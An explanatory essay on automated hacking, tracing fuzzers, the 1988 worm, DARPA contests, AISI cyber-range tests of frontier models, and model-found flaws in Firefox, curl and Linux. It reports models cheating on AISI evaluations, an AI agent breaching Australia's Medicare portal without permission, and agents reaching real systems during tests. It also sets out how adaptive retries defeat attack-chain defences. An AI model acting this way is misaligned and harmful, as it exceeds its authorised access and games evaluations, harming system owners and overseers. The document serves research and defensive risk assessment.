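A tool that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the next. A fuzzer can find the 41-character title that crashes Bookslip. The crash matters because the title is stored in memory next to the record of who is a librarian, rather than next to something like a colour setting. An exploit also needs a title with the right ending. The library may already have installed the patch, or may hold nothing worth stealing. Bookslip gives access only to borrowing records, so an attacker who wants the payroll files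 on another computer in the council offices needs a second weakness, perhaps a password somebody has used twice.

An intruder with a stolen password can also skip some of the list, because they don't need a flaw or an exploit. In Verizon's 2026 figures, well over half of breaches began with something other than an exploited vulnerability.

When the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on flawed code, the results showed a gap between finding a flaw and judging it. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, every model scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted. On a genuine flaw in a large software library, all nine leading models scored zero, though one had analysed the faulty component correctly before deciding it was safe. The consultancy's report contradicts these zeros by also crediting Anthropic's models with spotting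 the flaw, and one of them, Mythos, with understanding it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zeros reflect how the test was scored, not what happened in every attempt. Even if that is right, some models could spot the flaw but not exploit it.

### A worm, a fuzzer and an agent

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. By a rough guess at the time, this Internet worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then connected. It exploited two flaws in common software, one of them a missing length check much like Bookslip's, as well as weak passwords and machines that accepted logins from each other without a password. It found its next targets in address lists on each infected machine, and if one way in failed, it tried another.

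But Morris had found the flaws and written the exploits beforehand. The length-check exploit worked on only one type of computer, and the worm could not rewrite it for another. The worm also kept infecting machines that already had a copy, which slowed many of them to a halt and made it noticeable. It only just counts as automated hacking, because it adapted only by moving down a fixed list.

A fuzzer that reports a crash does not count as automated hacking. It adapts its inputs to Bookslip, but it runs on the tester's own computer and does not access anyone's library. It becomes part of automated hacking only if someone connects it to software that carries out the rest of the attack.

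The clearest case is an *AI agent* working in a network it has never seen. An AI agent is a general-purpose model that acts through software tools over many steps. When an action fails, it reads the error message and tries something else. This is automated hacking even if the agent finds no new flaw and relies only on reused passwords and insecure settings.

| Ability | 1988 worm | Fuzzer | Agent in an unfamiliar network |
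|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | No, Morris did | Yes | Yes, if it needs one |
| Judging whether it matters | No, Morris did | No | Yes |
| Making an exploit | No, Morris did | No | Yes, if it needs one |
| Choosing targets | Yes, from lists | No | Within the network |
| Linking steps | Yes, the same few each time | No | Yes |
| Adapting | Down a fixed list | Only its inputs | Yes |

In practice, a worm with a list written in advance would not do as well as the agent, because networks differ in too many ways for anyone to make the list long enough.

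### Why chains break

Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, the intruder has an 80% chance of success at each, and one failure ends the attempt. The intrusion then succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With 32 steps, the probability drops below 0.1%. An intruder needs about a 98% chance of success at each step to finish all 32 half the time.

Second chances change this a great deal. If the intruder notices a failure and can try again, with the same 80% chance each time, the five-step chain looks like this:

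| Tries per step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 96% | 82% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 96% |

So the sixth ability, adapting, can make up for mediocre performance at the other five. The table overstates the intruder's chances because it treats each try as independent. An intruder who fails because the library has patched Bookslip will fail again with the same exploit and needs a different approach.

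Defenders can use the same arithmetic. If they cut the intruder's chance of success at just one of the five steps from 80% to 20%, and the intruder gets one try at each step, the chance that the whole chain succeeds falls from 33% to 8%. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) made a related argument in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper for Google DeepMind. They called existing tests ad hoc and wanted evaluators to examine the whole attack chain, partly to help decide which defences deserve priority.

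*CyScenarioBench*, in which the testing company Irregular introduces a set of multi-stage test scenarios, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the operational risk, but they seem more likely to overestimate it, since missing these failures makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

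### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The first public test of machines doing several of these jobs together was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. More than 100 teams registered, and 28 reached the qualifying round in June 2015, where they had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Between them, they found flaws in 99 of the programs. Seven teams went on to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, which lasted eleven hours and allowed no human intervention.

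Each finalist's system defended its own copies of programs that were new to it and attacked its rivals' copies. It had to find flaws, patch them without slowing the programs down, write exploits, and divide its computing power among these jobs. The contest was more like a game than fuzzing is, because a system could analyze its opponents' patches and respond to their exploits. A system that combined guided fuzzing with symbolic execution earned the highest attack score. The overall winner was Mayhem, whose Pittsburgh developer, ForAllSecure, received $2 million.

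DARPA had simplified the problem a lot. The programs ran on an operating system made for the contest, which gave them only a few basic operations for interacting with the outside world and a single source of randomness. The programs could be as complicated as their writers liked (one simulated particle physics and another played chess). But the organisers supplied the targets, a referee checked every exploit, and winning did not require moving between computers on a real organisation's network. Of the six abilities, the final tested the first three thoroughly, adapting to some extent, and the other two hardly at all.

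Over the following days Mayhem competed against people in the yearly contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, and finished last of 15 teams. The organisers ran that contest on much the same simplified system, so unfamiliarity with the system can't explain the defeat. Brundage and colleagues wrote only a year or so after this result, which may explain their caution about how soon AI would overtake human hackers.

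### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and had the defensive goal of finding and patching flaws in real open-source software. In the final, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 tasks. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on general-purpose models.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results. Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. In the semifinal a year earlier the figures had been 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later put that number at 25, in ten projects, with patches for 12 of them. (In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists reported another 83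 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.)

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits, the company that came second, explains in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* that this is the cost of each successful submission. A crashing input counts as one submission and a patch as another, and several teams could score for the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, so each distinct planted flaw they found cost around $6,600, not counting the pay of the engineers who built the systems. That is over forty times DARPA's figure, though still not much for a serious flaw.

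Entrants in this contest proved a flaw by submitting an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing. Unlike the 2016 finalists, they did not have to write a working exploit. The software was much more realistic than in 2016, but the contest covered fewer of the steps in an attack.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the success needed AI. They ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same planted flaws, pointing it at the right parts of each program and giving it three attempts of up to six hours. It found 34 of the 63 flaws. It caught 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow elaborate formats. The contestants found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit general-purpose models with most of these. A model can work out from the code that the input must be, say, a compressed file with a particular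 structure inside, and write one. In 15 of the 22 cases, the task had also given the systems a recent change to the code, which indicated roughly where to look.

System breakdowns decided much of the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, and built most of its lead after close rivals' systems had stopped working. Another system produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw and then ran out of resources. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only the basic techniques, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. Such failures would matter at least as much to an intruder, who also needs software to run unattended for days.

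Automatic checks can also misjudge patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple patching agents the crashing inputs and let them write fixes. When people read the patches that had passed every automatic check, they found that 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. A bad patch for Bookslip might likewise prevent the crash but still let a long title overwrite the librarian record.

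### Models in simulated networks

Neither contest tested whether a machine could work its way through a network. Evaluators test this on a *cyber range*, a simulated network with its own computers, accounts and weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed results.

One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates an attack on a small company's network of about 20 computers. Getting from the first foothold to full control takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. It did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial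 site. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, which they surely are not, raising the success rate at each step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to go from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. Small gains in reliability compound over a long chain, which may partly explain why progress on these tests has looked so sudden.

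AISI also has a set of narrower tasks, each testing a skill such as exploiting a flaw in a website. It measures task length by the time an expert would need, and tracks the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours, on every attempt. Yet even its newer version failed on the 20-hour network four times in ten. Six tasks and two ranges are a small sample, but this gap would be expected if joining steps together is a separate difficulty.

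A model may also stall because it lacks one particular skill. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, kept pace with a widely used Anthropic model up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then got stuck. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a progress curve like this can't show whether the step was too hard or the model had lost track of a long plan. The same page says a full-length attempt costs about $85 with the Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

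Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, vary by type of task in much the same way. The commentator Alex Goryachev reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark on which the previous model reached 78.5%. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once. On scenarios it had to complete from start to finish, adapting and recovering from errors, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

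Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. The labels evidently don't match what is hard for a model, since it solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones.

### Zero Energy

Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path that the builders had planted for a model to find. This made the tests easier than they looked, because a solution always existed. For its next range, Zero Energy, AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to build a network with stronger security and no planted path. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

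AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

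How the models did this matters more for the list of abilities than how fast they did it. When existing tools were not enough, they formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools of their own. Constantin adds that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. The 1988 worm, by contrast, relied on a fixed list. A model that can think of another approach after a failure does not need to get every step right the first time.

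GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 12 completed runs, but a model with a true success rate of 80% would do that about 7% of the time. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are weaker evidence of how often the model would get into a different one. It averaged 59% on Irregular's scenarios.

Still, the models did far better than AISI had expected. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had thought models would take much longer to beat the range. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), NCSC argues that the progress of such models changes how every organisation should calculate its risk. For now, the result seems limited to the very strongest models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of one open-weight and one closed model on newer, better-secured ranges, and neither model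 completed the hardest one.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so GPT-6.2 Astra would not behave the same way for members of the public. A mistake in the setup also gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" included a head start by design, since the attack began with access to the network. People chose the target in all of these tests, so there is little evidence about how well a model would choose its own.

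Scores can also be misleading because a model may cheat, reaching the answer through a shortcut in the test instead of the skill the test is meant to measure. The model may then get credit for an ability it does not have. In July 2026 AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The most important omission is active defenders. "The Last Ones" had none, nor any defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI said in April that it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy was much better secured, but it also had no security team watching.

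Defenders make second tries less valuable. In the earlier example of five steps, with two tries at each and an 80% chance of success per try, an intruder passes all five 82% of the time. If every failed first try has a 50% chance of alerting someone who throws the intruder out, the chance of passing each step falls from 96% to 88%, and the chance of passing all five falls to 53%. An agent that works by trial and error makes many failed attempts, and on a range without defenders those attempts use up only time and tokens (the chunks of text by which companies charge for a model's work).

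RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that go beyond passive, vulnerable systems and include active defenders, and AISI has said it is working on ranges with monitoring and real-time response. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports an early result, in which attacking agents succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time once an automated defender began closing off routes and changing rules while they worked. The paper comes from Alias Robotics, which develops automated security tools and so has an interest in that result, and the spread is so wide that the outcome must depend heavily on the network and the defender's setup. Still, the result suggests that a success rate measured on an undefended range is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

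## General-purpose models as flaw finders

The agents that broke into AISI's simulated networks run on general-purpose models. Since late 2024, such models have also found thousands of flaws in real software, far more than any neural fuzzer has. Brundage and colleagues had imagined a neural network that would identify interesting program states for a fuzzer, whereas general-purpose models can read the program's code, as a human reviewer does.

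### A by-product of learning to program

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they did not explicitly train it to find flaws, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Writing for Google Cloud in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Francis deSouza (2026) agrees that general-purpose models can excel at finding flaws without being built for it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the company's security agent ran on GPT-5, which the public was also using for everyday tasks.

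"Not explicitly" leaves room for indirect training. A model that learns to program gets a lot of practice at finding and fixing bugs, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. Outsiders also can't inspect Anthropic's training data. By November 2026 OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber, which, as its name suggests, is a version of its general model for security work, so the skill is no longer purely a by-product.

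### What reading adds to fuzzing

A fuzzer can make Bookslip e-mail borrowing histories to strangers a million times without finding the privacy flaw, because it detects only that e-mails are going out. A model that reads the code may find a comment such as "send to the reader's registered address" and report that the code takes the address from the slip instead. Even without the comment, the model can flag this as a possible flaw, because it has learned enough about libraries to predict that strangers should not get borrowing records.

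Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on most phones, cars and televisions. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says that AI tools can detect comments that contradict the code, which older tools don't. The models have also learned the published rules for the protocols curl uses and how other people's software libraries behave, so they can flag code that seems to break those rules or makes a wrong assumption about a library. They can also check code written for kinds of computer on which the curl team can't run its other tools.

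To find flaws this way, a model has to work out what the programmer intended, and it can get that wrong. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but curl's documentation already described three of them as limitations.

Most of the evidence still concerns memory errors, like Bookslip's missing length check. Most of the flaws Anthropic has published are of this type, but some are failures to check a certificate, a signature or a user's permissions, which need not crash anything. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because software can confirm them. With such a checker, all 112 of an earlier model's reports on the Firefox browser turned out to be real. No comparable checker exists for Bookslip's privacy flaw, so the published numbers probably understate how many logic errors models notice. They also give little indication of how often models are wrong about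 such errors.

Fuzzers are still useful, and models have made them easier to set up. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers from Trail of Bits used OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. They had a model build a complete fuzzing laboratory, with dozens of places to feed in test inputs, in less than a day. They estimated that the same work would take people at least several weeks. They also compared different programs that implement the same protocol, as the compiler researchers had done for C. The models wrote the special code normally needed to connect each program to the test within days.

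The same project revived the 2018 report's idea of learning from past vulnerabilities. The engineers gave models the public records of old flaws and had them look for similar mistakes elsewhere. Other models discarded duplicates and doubtful cases. Trail of Bits found the models especially good at this kind of search. The method is much closer to what Brundage and colleagues described in their analysis than to the fuzzers in their WannaLaugh story.

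### Big Sleep and Firefox

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, built the agent Big Sleep. Google's *A summer of security* dates its first real-world find, a flaw in the widely used database program SQLite, to November 2024. In the summer of 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had helped to identify another SQLite flaw, which only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google's threat analysts also contributed, and SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* notes that the company refused to explain how the agent had foiled the attack. The case is good evidence that an agent can help with urgent defence, but nobody outside Google can tell how much Big Sleep contributed to the finding.

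Firefox shows progress more clearly, because two generations of model examined it within a few months. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it had fixed in the browser in 2025. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. Some of the difference may come from a longer or more expensive search. But the work with Opus 4.6 had already removed some of the easier flaws, which should have made the remaining ones harder for Mythos Preview to find.

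Anthropic had first given Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations, which together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the rate of false reports to be lower than human testers'.

### From candidates to patches

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of what its models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

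| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The rows are not successive subsets, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says human review is the slow step.

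The firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be valid, but Anthropic warns against relying on that figure. It includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers won't fix, perhaps because users can't normally reach the affected code. The firms also prioritize candidates that look serious, so the share of valid flaws could well be lower among the remaining 31,590.

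curl's maintainers use a stricter test, and their results look very different. Of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in May, they accepted one, of low severity. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent them another 45. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts: five vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports of things that were not bugs, and one that had the matter backwards. (The patch proposed for that last one would have created the vulnerability it warned about.)

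Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real mistake, which is close to Anthropic's own rate. Only 11% identified something the maintainers would call a vulnerability. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. curl is also an extreme case, since people have fuzzed and audited it for years and the project had just raised its bar for a low-severity flaw. But an Anthropic researcher used the scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, which the maintainers have since fixed.

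Models also tend to overrate how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the published findings that had ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In Anthropic's own check of 198 reports, however, the contractors it hired agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Maintainers know best how people use their software, so their ratings deserve more weight, though they may have reason to play down flaws in their own work. Garrity found other discrepancies, such as a dashboard that showed 421 patched flaws when the detailed list showed 202. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, still calls AI tools incredibly valuable for finding them.

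The evidence is mixed on whether Mythos Preview was much better than other models at finding flaws. Stenberg thought the excitement was mostly marketing, as other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier likewise says it is "just not true" that the model finds flaws better than its rivals. The Firefox figures suggest that it does. The curl and Firefox results are consistent if curl, with 176,000 lines of code, had few flaws left that any model could find, while a browser had many. But SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the May scan found 18 more vulnerabilities in curl, one of them 25 years old, so one scan that finds almost nothing is weak evidence that a program is safe.

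### Linux, costs and human help

OpenAI's largest published result concerns the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a single run of an automated system that searched the kernel for flaws, tested what it found and wrote patches. The system identified 1,724 flaws, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). It confirmed in tests that 948 of them would let someone with an ordinary account take control of the machine, and wrote a patch for each of those.

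Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, adds that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. That would leave about 630 new ones, still a very large number for one run. It is harder to judge how useful the patches are, because a generated patch does nothing until a maintainer accepts it, and Zhang and colleagues found that a patch can pass every automatic check and still be wrong.

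The Linux run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's list prices, or about $1,270 per confirmed flaw. Anthropic's searches were smaller. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. They got several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. They spent roughly $10,000 on the video software FFmpeg and found, among others, a 16-year-old flaw that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed.

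The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular flaw on each try, a thousand independent tries have about a 63% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The cost of finding the flaw this way should include all thousand tries.

These figures leave out people's wages. Nearly all of the flaws Anthropic found came from runs in which nobody intervened after the first instruction, but people had chosen the software, built the set-up and checked the results. In *Patch the Planet*, engineers reviewed every finding before any maintainer saw it. OpenAI says this was necessary because its models produce many false positives along with the real flaws. By June 2026 the project had identified hundreds of security issues, and maintainers had merged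 dozens of patches.

A company can also set its tool to report less. During the trial of Codex Security, the successor to Aardvark, OpenAI cut false positives by more than half, according to The Decoder. In 30 days the tool flagged 792 critical vulnerabilities in 1.2 million code changes, or about one in every 1,500. OpenAI explains that maintainers had complained of too many poor reports.

### How much of AlphaGo is left

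These models are arguably AlphaGo's descendants. AlphaGo Zero improved because every game had a winner that a machine could determine. AI companies now train general-purpose models with similar reinforcement learning, using mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks where the code must pass tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published its method in January 2025, raised a model's score on an American high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71% this way. Programming tasks meet AlphaGo Zero's four conditions fairly well, since a computer can run the code exactly, with little computing power and as often as needed, and the tests give a clear result.

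The search for flaws also looks similar to AlphaGo's search. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate which parts of a program were likely to have flaws, which is roughly the role of AlphaGo's policy network. The model then made many attempts to find flaws, software checked the results for memory errors, and another copy of the model threw out findings that were real but unimportant.

Trying many things and keeping what passes a test is older than AlphaGo, and fuzzers have done it since 1990. AlphaGo's search was special because each simulation changed the averages and visit counts that determined where to look next. In Carlini and colleagues' description, the thousand runs are separate, and none uses the results of another. Within a single run, the model does some looking ahead when it forms a hypothesis, tests it and revises it, but this happens in its written reasoning, without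 a tree or a selection rule. DeepSeek's researchers tried AlphaGo's kind of tree search and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. One problem was that a text can continue in far more ways than a board game can.

The other big difference is human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone, whereas a general-purpose model starts with an enormous amount of human writing, including code, manuals and accounts of old vulnerabilities. In this respect it is closer to the 2016 AlphaGo, which imitated strong players before it practised against itself. But the human data that AlphaGo learned from contained only moves, with no explanation of their purpose, and a model needs to know what the code is for to catch Bookslip's privacy flaw.

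Self-play seems to have no clear counterpart here, because Bookslip isn't an opponent for a model or for a fuzzer. A company could train one model to write flawed code and another to find the flaws, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI credits its results to anything like that.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has built two systems that fall between AlphaGo and the flaw finders. AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A proof in Lean is like a game of Go in that each step is a move, the checker enforces the rules, and a complete proof is a win. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and a tree search. Instead of playing an opponent, it practised on about 80 million problem statements, most of which another model had translated from ordinary mathematical language.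 To solve the hardest problems, it also practised on variations of them.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof took up to three days on them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

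A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard within the contestants' time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary English. So in mathematics too, a system built around AlphaGo's method led until more general models overtook it. But the general models had also been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that AlphaGo's ideas had stopped mattering.

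AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, works more like a fuzzer. It keeps a collection of programs, uses a language model to alter the promising ones, scores each new version automatically and keeps the best for further changes. The language model doesn't learn from the scores. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve depends on a score that rises gradually as a program improves, and a search for crashes mostly lacks such a score, as the "bad!" example showed.

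| | Starts from human text or games | Learns from machine-checked results | Plays itself | Searches a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | No, practises on problems | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | Keeps the best programs, but the model stays the same | No | No, keeps a collection |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Yes | Probably, in its general training | No, as far as is known | No |

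The last row is qualified with "probably" because Anthropic has not published its training details. If the entry is right, reinforcement learning on checkable results is the main thing the flaw finders share with AlphaGo.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning, giving both versions the same budget to look for known flaws in software they had not seen. If the earlier version found nearly as many flaws, the skill would have come mostly from human text. If it found few, there would be a strong case for crediting reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo also used. We can't separate the two by comparing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, because the newer model may differ in its training text, size and reinforcement learning all at once.

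Another test would use the same model but, without changing how the program runs, remove the code's comments and replace its meaningful names, so that "borrowing_history" became "x17". If the model then found far fewer flaws, that would mean it had relied on what people wrote about the code. To measure the role of search, researchers could compare separate runs with runs guided by earlier results, spending the same amount on each approach. AlphaGo Zero gained over 2,000 Elo points from looking ahead, and nobody has published a comparable figure for flaw-finding.

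The kinds of flaw that models find already offer some evidence. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which used AlphaGo's method, beat KataGo with a trick that nobody was known to have used before. As of May 2026, Stenberg had seen AI tools report only familiar kinds of vulnerability in curl, as one would expect from models that had mostly learned from people. This evidence isn't conclusive. Slashdot reports that OpenAI's Linux tests included at least ten previously unknown techniques, though a model trained on human text might reach those by recombining what it had read. The before-and-after comparison would be more informative, and it could be done without Anthropic or OpenAI because some makers of open-weight models publish versions from both stages of training.

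## Documented malicious use compared with the warning

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly searched software for flaws to get them fixed, whereas Brundage and colleagues worried about malicious use. In 2018 they knew of no documented attack that had used AI, but companies and governments have since reported many, most of them in 2026.

### Malicious use, testing and accidents

Under the 2018 report's definition, a use of AI is malicious if somebody intends it to undermine another person's or organisation's security, so the same software can have both legitimate and malicious uses. If the village council hires a firm to break into Bookslip and report back, that is authorised testing, even if a thief would run the same program without permission. Much of the software that attackers used in autumn 2026 was originally made for such tests.

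In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach was an accident rather than malicious use because, as far as is known, nobody at OpenAI intended it. It was not an authorised test either, since nobody had given permission. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not hear about it until September, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports similar cases that summer, in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

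The Medicare breach is therefore evidence that an agent can get into a real organisation's system, which tests on simulated networks had left in some doubt. It is not evidence that criminals did what the 2018 report warned of. Accident and misuse can also be hard to distinguish, because the portal's owner might see much the same traces whether the agent had strayed from its task or a criminal had sent it. If a company kept running an agent unchanged after one break-in, it would also be hard to call the next one an accident.

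### From Anthropic's customers to a zero-day

The most detailed reports of 2025 came from Anthropic, which could read what the attackers had typed into its model. In August it reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to work out how much ransom to demand from each. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made a handful of decisions in each intrusion.

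Only a few of those intrusions succeeded, and some of the logins the model listed as stolen did not work. In *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, nevertheless presents the campaign as a complete change in cyberwarfare. Paganini (2026) was more restrained in *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits*, describing fully autonomous attacks as still limited in May 2026.

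Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) also reported that attackers no longer used AI only to save time. Some were now deploying malicious software that used AI to change its own behaviour while it ran.

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the case closest to the 2018 warning. For the first time, Google had found attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Prominent criminal groups had planned to use the exploit together in a mass attack. The flaw was in a popular free tool for managing computers through a web page, and it let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch.

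The exploit may never have harmed anyone. Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals made errors that probably hindered them. SiliconANGLE also calls this the first confirmed case, a firmer claim than Google's, which is qualified with "we believe".

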